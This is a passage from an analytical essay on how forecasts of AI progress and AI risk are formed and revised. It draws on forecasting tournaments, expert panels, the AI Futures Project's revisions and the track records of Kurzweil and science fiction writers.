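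Daily use is the easiest of the four to test by experiment. An ordinary firm that is introducing AI agents could give them to a randomly chosen half of its employees first, and ask both halves every few months what they think AI will be able to do by 2030. Anthropic came close to this in the companion report that Financial Express describes, which compared the output of 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with that of 74 who hadn't. The engineers weren't assigned at random, but asking them what they expected from AI before and after they adopted the agents would have shown whether their expectations rose with use.

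A few extra questions would help detect a selection effect even in an ordinary survey. Researchers could ask AI staff and the public when they expect fusion power or settlements on Mars. People at an AI company have no special knowledge of these subjects, and most have no financial interest in them. If the staff expected them much sooner than the public did, part of their confidence in AI would probably come from a general faith in technology that they had before they were hired.

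## Whether arguments and events change minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts and superforecasters to debate how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. If people doubt such forecasts mainly because they haven't heard the arguments, the debate should have brought the two groups closer together.

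### Four months of paid argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or catastrophic risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions.

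Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute rewarded accurate forecasts about the next few years, written reasons that persuaded other people, and good guesses at what the other participants would say.

A "catastrophe" meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in population to below 5,000. These were the medians when the debate was over:

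| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts still put the probability of extinction caused by AI at about eight times the superforecasters' estimate.

These are forecasts of harm, so they measure belief in powerful AI only indirectly. Someone who expects superintelligence but thinks it will be harmless would also give a low figure. Most participants expected AGI by 2100. When the institute later asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose only to 1 per cent. Doubt that AGI will come therefore explains only part of their low estimates.

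Several participants blamed the format for the lack of change in people's views. One, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for comments on a forecast and having forgotten the reasoning by the time they came. Another doubted that comment threads suited such a complex subject and had wanted to set up calls. Fifty-one per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore better evidence about written exchanges between busy strangers than about argument in general.

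One superforecaster who was worried about AI found that many others saw its recent progress as another round of hype. The superforecaster's main success was with someone who couldn't see how a machine would ever understand cause and effect. Pointing that person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, made the problem seem solvable. This suggests that an argument can remove a specific doubt, though the worried superforecaster suspected that the other person had similar doubts that never came up.

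Some of the disagreement may have had little to do with AI. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which facts about AI can't explain. Perhaps they think the world is fragile in general. Who took part may also have mattered, since 42 per cent of the experts but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, and many effective altruists consider AI a grave danger.

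People with similar views may also express "very unlikely" with different numbers. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had mostly thought about the risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this on them.

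Other attempts at persuasion had similarly modest effects. Field's short warnings hardly changed AI experts' views, and balanced information about nanotechnology pushed people with different values in opposite directions. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 also did little, at least at first, to change the superforecasters' and experts' views. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's participants in May 2023, after both releases, most kept their earlier forecasts.

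### Looking for the question that divides them

For its next, smaller project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to find out why (Josh Rosenberg and co-authors, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The "concerned" group were experts, and the "sceptical" group were mainly superforecasters. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

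| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, but the two groups moved by similar amounts in odds, which suit very small probabilities better. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. Neither group was obviously more stubborn, and the concerned group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

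The participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. A useful crux had to have an answer by 2030. For each candidate question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely they would think a catastrophe was after a yes and after a no. The researchers could then calculate how much each person should expect their estimate of catastrophe to change, and how much they should expect the gap between two people's estimates to shrink.

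In an example with made-up numbers, a concerned person at 20 per cent would go to 26 after a yes and 14 after a no, while a sceptic at 0.12 per cent would go to 0.8 after a yes and 0.04 after a no. The gap between them, now 19.9 points, would grow to 25.2 after a yes, because the concerned person's estimate would rise by more points, and shrink to 14.0 after a no. If the chance of a yes is 30 per cent, the expected gap is 0.3 × 25.2 + 0.7 × 14.0, or about 17.3 points, so learning the answer would close an expected 13 per cent of the gap.

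None of the real questions did as well as that. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

Forecasts from the earlier tournament may help explain why. The people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-term developments. In the earlier example, a piece of news had a 50 per cent chance of appearing if the Singularity was coming and a 10 per cent chance if it wasn't. The enthusiast who gave the Singularity a 30 per cent chance should have expected the news with a probability of 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10, or 22 per cent, and the sceptic who gave it 1 per cent should have put the probability at only about 10 per cent. If two people who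 disagree about the Singularity give the *same* probability to a piece of news, and agree on how likely it would be with and without a coming Singularity, then it must be equally likely in both cases. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing it can't bring their estimates of the Singularity closer.

The concerned and sceptical groups were much closer when Rosenberg and his co-authors asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including very low well-being and a large fall in population. The sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage and how extreme it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how fast the world changes. But the study covered 22 people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common this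 pattern is.

### The same question, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can show how events affect people's views. The institute surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly, on a different set of topics each month. It asked them in summer 2025 how much AI would matter by 2040, and asked again in April and May 2026.

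Respondents used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Each person divided 100 per cent probability among the levels, and these percentages were used to calculate an average expected level. The table covers people who answered both times.

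| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all moved up. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

The averages moved by only a fifth of a level in nine months, even though AI improved quickly in that time. The shift is clearer in the outcomes that forecasters thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 per cent, and the most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

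Most participants hardly moved, with 74 per cent staying within one point of their first answer. Another 15 per cent went up by more than one point, and 11 per cent went down by more than one point. It is hard to think of news from those months that would justify such a large fall. If most of the falls happened because people rarely answer a difficult question the same way twice, about as many of the rises probably happened for the same reason. Only around 4 per cent of participants would then have made a large upward move because of something they had learned.

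By 2026 the superforecasters expected AI to advance at least as fast as the experts did. The median superforecaster and the median expert each gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI comes, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, but the public expected a nearer milestone later than the other two groups did. That milestone was AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

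In the 2022 tournament the order was reversed. The median superforecaster expected that in 2060 AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The median expert expected this in 2045. The two projects had different participants, so this doesn't prove that any particular superforecaster changed their mind.

### The revisions of November 2026

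A few specialists changed their views much more. The AI Futures Project had already revised its forecast dates several times. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reports that the group moved them later at the end of 2025, because progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, then gave a date of around 2030.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. It forecast when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded from measurements that the length of coding task AI could manage was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo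 had also been impressed by a new Anthropic model. He now judged that AI would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, where he had previously said three.

The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. It concerned a later milestone, when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. In November, the whole group expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

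Lifland and colleagues called the METR report their biggest single reason for revising their forecast, because it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up and even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4 per cent chance by November. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50 per cent chance of such a speed-up by then if it was. The likelihood ratio is at least 50 ÷ 4, or 12.5, which raises the 10 per cent to at least about 58 per cent. Bayes' rule can therefore require a sudden large revision.

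That calculation treats METR's estimate as a fact. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic producing it, according to Mother Jones, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. If METR had a one-in-five chance of reporting such a speed-up when the real one was smaller, the likelihood ratio would drop to about 2.6, and the 10 per cent probability would rise only to 22 per cent.

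Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion in several other ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave a date by the end of 2027, as did a graph of the share of Anthropic's research done by AI. Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave a date of mid-2028, and the group's full model, run with METR's figure, gave February 2027. These dates agree fairly well, but most of the inputs come from one company.

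The METR report also led other people in AI safety to revise their forecasts. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown.

These revisions aren't independent, because AI safety is a small field and many of its forecasters were responding to the same report. A mistake in the report would mislead them all. People who had read it also reached different conclusions. Mowshowitz thought it somewhat less likely than not that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome. Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time, and found that it had grown much more slowly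 between June and October than *AI 2027* implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published figures of the same quality. The two sides were therefore revising their forecasts largely on evidence from different companies.

### Stubborn or unsurprised

Someone who fully expected an event has no reason to change their mind when it happens. A panel whose forecasts hardly change may therefore consist of very good forecasters or very stubborn ones.

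Earlier forecasts help to tell these apart, and they suggest that most people did not expect the events. When the panel began its spring 2026 survey, the record for software tasks at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR announced a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in a wider set of forecasts, in which superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

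So they should have changed their answers, but it is less obvious by how much. The answer to the question about 2040 depends on how AI spreads through the economy as well as on what it can do, so anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow could reasonably leave their answer almost unchanged.

People who start from a very low credence should also expect it to change very little. Claims that deserve a credence of 1 per cent will turn out to be false 99 times out of 100, and each time the credence will fall by only one point. Superforecasters who gave extinction caused by AI a 0.38 per cent chance and stayed there are therefore not necessarily stubborn. Staying at 50 per cent through years of relevant news would be stronger evidence of stubbornness.

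The direction of the changes is also informative, because a credence should already allow for whatever its holder expects to learn. Someone who is sure that next year's news will take them from 20 to 40 per cent should be at 40 now. Over a long series, a good forecaster's revisions should therefore go up about as readily as down, and a long run in one direction means that the forecaster keeps reacting too little. Mowshowitz accused people of reacting too little, since Anthropic and OpenAI had described their internal pace for months before METR confirmed it.

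The record is too short to settle whether arguments and events change minds. In its four updates from December 2025 to November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast later once and earlier three times, once only slightly. If each update were equally likely to go either way, at least three of the four would go in the same direction more than half the time. The panel has repeated its question about 2040 only once.

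### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations of belief and disbelief lead one to expect different kinds of movement:

| Cause of the disagreement | Response to arguments | Response to events |
|---|---|---|
| Hope and stories | Believers ignore objections | Believers accept encouraging news and find excuses for disappointments |
| Unfamiliarity and habit | Sceptics come round once they understand the case | Events keep surprising sceptics, always in the same direction |
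| Different starting assumptions | People move only if the argument is new to them | Everyone moves the same way, though gaps may widen before they close |

The tournament counts against a simple version of the second explanation. Its sceptics were exposed to the case for concern for months and mostly kept their views, although few of them may have studied it closely. The very small change in the public's views also counts against it, because the people who know least about AI should have had the most to learn from nine months of news, though they may not have followed it. The superforecasters fit the explanation better, since they had underestimated progress and then changed their views the most.

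If people disagree only because they start from different assumptions, those who expect the same near-term events should still disagree about the distant future, as they did in 2022. The later narrowing of the gap between experts and superforecasters also fits this explanation. But the explanation is hard to test because it allows gaps to grow or shrink. It would be less plausible if many people's views moved in opposite directions in response to the same AI news, as happened with readers of the nanotechnology paragraphs. The 11 per cent of panellists whose estimates fell sharply might be a small example of this, or might be noise.

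Hope is the hardest of the three to test now, because most recent news has been of faster progress, which would persuade wishful and careful thinkers alike. Disappointing news distinguishes them better. When progress fell behind *AI 2027* in 2025, its authors measured the shortfall and moved their dates back, which someone who needed the prediction to be true would have been reluctant to do. But this is only one small group's response to a mild disappointment. We would learn far more about why people believe these predictions if AI stopped improving for a year or two.

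## Whose forecasts have been accurate

Perhaps nobody is good at predicting when transformative technology will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala saw reason to expect this before they looked at any predicted dates. Research had identified features of the tasks at which experts develop good judgement, and they found that predicting the date of human-level AI had almost none of them.

### A task that suits nobody

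| Experts tend to judge well when | Predicting the date of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They soon learn whether they were right | They may wait decades |
| The task repeats | The event happens once |
| They can split the problem into parts | They can, but many don't |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Many rely on a feeling |
| People expect some errors | People do |

Quick feedback is among the most important conditions for accurate forecasting. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right. Someone who predicted in 1970 that machines would match people by 2000 had to wait thirty years to find out, and had no chance to practise in the meantime.

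Experts can improve their chances of being right by breaking the problem into steps, testing themselves on shorter-range predictions, or turning their reasoning into an explicit model. Simple models that use experts' criteria often predict more accurately than the experts themselves.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between steady work, whose duration people can often estimate, and new insights, whose timing nobody knows how to estimate. Their example of something that needs a new insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many forecasters had argued that human-level AI would arrive once computers were as powerful as the brain. That argument works only if AI needs no new insights, which the forecasters often didn't show.

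All this is a reason to expect poor forecasts, but it is weaker evidence than a record of poor forecasts would be. Part of it is also out of date, because forecasters now predict AI's scores on standard tests a few months ahead and soon learn how accurate they were. This gives them practice that earlier generations lacked, at least on short-range questions.

### Always about twenty years away

Of the 95 predicted dates that Armstrong and Sotala analysed, 62 came from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, other writers and amateurs. The experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years. Both groups favoured much the same waiting time, with 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent) placing AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

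One unkind explanation for forecasts of twenty years is that the date is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no group of predictors stood out and that everyone should be much less certain about dates.

The advice is sensible, but the data are weak evidence of who was more accurate. With so few predictions, the difference between the two percentages has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Experts and non-experts could also favour the same waiting time for different reasons. All 15 predictions that had come due failed, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so they can't be used to compare good forecasters with bad ones.

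The habit of predicting human-level AI in twenty years may even produce a correct forecast. Someone who made that prediction in 2010 was naming 2030, which no longer looks foolish. But if every generation makes the same prediction, one will eventually be right without special knowledge.

Status was an unreliable guide to accuracy in the early days of AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research became a field. The leading scientists who wrote it hoped for significant advances in a single summer, which was far too optimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field in the 1960s, foresaw its difficulties much better. Armstrong and his colleagues thought that a reasonable person at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group.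 However, these are famous cases, and people may remember Dreyfus partly because he was right.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The tournament on existential risk allows a fairer comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

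Four of the questions were about AI's performance on difficult tests. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

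| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The four results share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Anyone who foresaw that would have done well on all of them. If we count them as a single test, what happened was only about 3 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns and get about 65, which would be a much stronger reason to trust the experts.

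Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An educated sample of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance between an average performer and one near the bottom 3 per cent.

The questions about green technology help to explain why the experts did no better overall:

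| In 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology, where they overestimated carbon capture sixtyfold. People may choose to specialise in a technology because they expect a lot from it, as new employees of AI companies probably do. If so, experts' optimism will make them look like better forecasters when their field speeds up than when it stalls.

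Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change will be accurate in most years but will miss every transformation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

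The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. They found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The results so far therefore favour neither the experts' higher estimates of the danger from AI nor the superforecasters' lower ones.

### How enthusiasts did over one year

People who expect AI to advance very fast have also made forecasts that others could check. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project and one other group, covers 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most of them joined through an AI website's newsletter and social media posts. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

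| | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple office tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
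| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record for a group with such extreme expectations. They were close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by almost half, though the survey gave them an outdated starting figure that would have lowered their answers. They expected public concern about AI to be roughly three times as high as it was.

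The respondents' record doesn't show that their expectations for 2030 are right. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were, if anything, slightly less accurate than those who expected them later. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores correctly and still misjudge how much those scores matter outside the test. The respondents were also forecasting only one year ahead, compared with three in the tournament, and by 2025 everyone had seen what language models could do.

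### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 the institute's regular panel considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one by then. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent, and a quarter put it below 30.

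About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that it was valid. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the Clay institute's president told the BBC its rules came from "a pre-AI era". The institute hasn't decided whether to pay.

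The experts thought the event more likely than not, so their 60 per cent was not a mistake, but the timing of the event should have surprised them. If the chance is the same every year, 60 per cent over fifteen years is about 6 per cent a year. Even an expert who said 81 per cent would have given the first year only about a 10 per cent chance, and one who said 30 per cent would have given it about 2 per cent.

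Mathematicians were surprised too. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that in October an AI system had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The proof is a very good example of the kind of event that Armstrong and Sotala say nobody can date.

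People may have been surprised partly because they misjudged the mathematical problem, not just AI's abilities. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a draft of more than 900 pages towards a different proof without using AI, though he says it is far from ready. If he succeeds, it will mean the problem was closer to a human solution than people thought.

### Other forecasts that AI has overtaken

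AI has also passed several of the panel's forecasts about test results, some of them years early.

| What the panel forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 | Experts: 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Best score on the same test by the end of 2030 | Experts: 33% | The same 33% |
| AI beats superforecasters on a forecasting test | Superforecasters: by 2028 | Probably level by July 2026 |

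The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, where experts forecast 14 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The gap is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts' forecast was equivalent to about two, so they were too low by about three problems. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, so together they had already solved three.

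The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast how long a software task AI would reliably complete, meaning 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026. The result METR announced in May had already passed the public's forecast of 3 hours and came close to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. AI has probably passed those two since then, because it now often finishes day-long tasks, though perhaps not 80 per cent of the time.

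ForecastBench compares how well people and AI systems predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, and that one ranked above their median on questions taken from prediction markets. In the panel's earlier survey, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat their score by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes the survey's published summary for leaving out much of the nuance in the full report. Matching superforecasters falls short of beating them, but they still seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting.

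Extending the trend, a method individuals couldn't beat in the tournament, has failed here as well. One group of researchers measured how long a task AI can manage without writing out its reasoning, based on the time the task would take a person. From results up to April 2026, they expected AI to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports their test of an OpenAI model later that year. They estimated that it could manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes, and the bottom of their widest range was 8 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test, but even 8 minutes is well ahead of the trend.

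Checking forecasts before their dates arrive can reveal only underestimates of AI progress. If AI reaches a score in 2026 that was predicted for 2030, the forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. The list of overtaken predictions is good evidence that many people underestimated AI, but it would look similar if just as many had overestimated it, because their errors wouldn't show yet. Forecasts whose dates have passed are fairer evidence. The 2022 questions about AI had reached their dates, and people underestimated progress on those too.

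### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has published far more predictions for specific dates than most people, and he once counted 102 of 108 as correct. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) asked nine volunteers to rate 172 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2009, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A separate group recruited through a volunteering website did the same. Years later, 34 volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the totals.

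| | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2009, first group | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| For 2009, second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| For 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate over twenty years than over ten, and far less accurate than he believed over both periods. The engineer Dan Luu marked him even more harshly, finding 7 per cent accuracy in a list of predictions for which an admirer had claimed 86 per cent. The lists used in these assessments differ, but much of the gap in scores must come from the marking. Many of the predictions are vague, so whether they pass depends on how strict the reader is.

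It is also hard to say what score would be good. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told the volunteers to ignore how specific or obvious a prediction was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as a success. The prediction they judged most accurate was that an underclass would still exist. But a detailed prediction can fail in many ways, and Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was well above chance for predictions like these.

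Luu blames Kurzweil's errors on his habit of seeing accelerating growth everywhere and rounding figures up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual rise at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil's hope of living forever may have contributed to this error, but he made the same kind of error about computer chips, which suggests that his theory of growth misled him at least as much as his hopes did.

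One reader who graded Ray Kurzweil's earlier predictions thought he had done better on software than on hardware and biology. Speech recognition and machine translation arrived a little late, but carbon nanotube chips and convincing virtual touch did not arrive. His most important forecast is about software. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, which was an unusual view at the time. The AI Futures Project now expects AI that can replace a company's researchers before that date. Kurzweil's mistakes about other technologies are a weak reason to discount his AI forecast heavily.

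### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a test of whether science fiction writers make terrible predictions, as they should if writing science fiction makes people lose touch with reality. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people who predict the distant future are always wrong. He asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. All three were famous for their stories, so he was not choosing people because their predictions had come true.

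Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. The scorers judged whether each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty from 1 (something people already knew) to 5 (something no trend pointed to). The table covers predictions made at least thirty years ahead, except those too ambiguous to score. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Correct predictions | All | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, about technology and dated |
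|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their telephone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that people would do business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have found it.

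Karnofsky calls Asimov's record of predictions impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. That seems fair, though the accuracy scores are uncertain. Many predictions had no date, so Arb filled in the author's average. The scorers also rated difficulty in hindsight, when it is hard to remember what once seemed unlikely. Counting the ambiguous predictions as wrong would lower the overall scores to 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 per cent for Clarke and 28 per cent for Heinlein.

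Professional futurists did about as well. According to a study Karnofsky cites, about 45 per cent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a respected book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were accurate. Muehlhauser, who reviewed that study, thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90 to 95 per cent confident in their forecasts. Karnofsky concludes that people can make interesting long-range predictions that come true nearly half the time, but that they are too sure of them. Two of the three novelists did no worse than the professionals, which counts against the idea that immersion in science fiction ruins a person's judgement, though three novelists can't tell us much about science fiction writers in general, still less about their readers.

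Luu found that people with deep knowledge of an industry made much more accurate predictions than futurists with one big idea. By his strict standard, the programmer Steve Yegge, who had worked at Amazon and Google, was right about half the time, compared with 3 per cent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 per cent for the futurist Patrick Dixon. Luu admits that he picked the successful forecasters from memory after every futurist on his original list had done badly. He would have been less likely to remember an insider whose predictions failed.

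### Hundreds of predictions, a handful of tests

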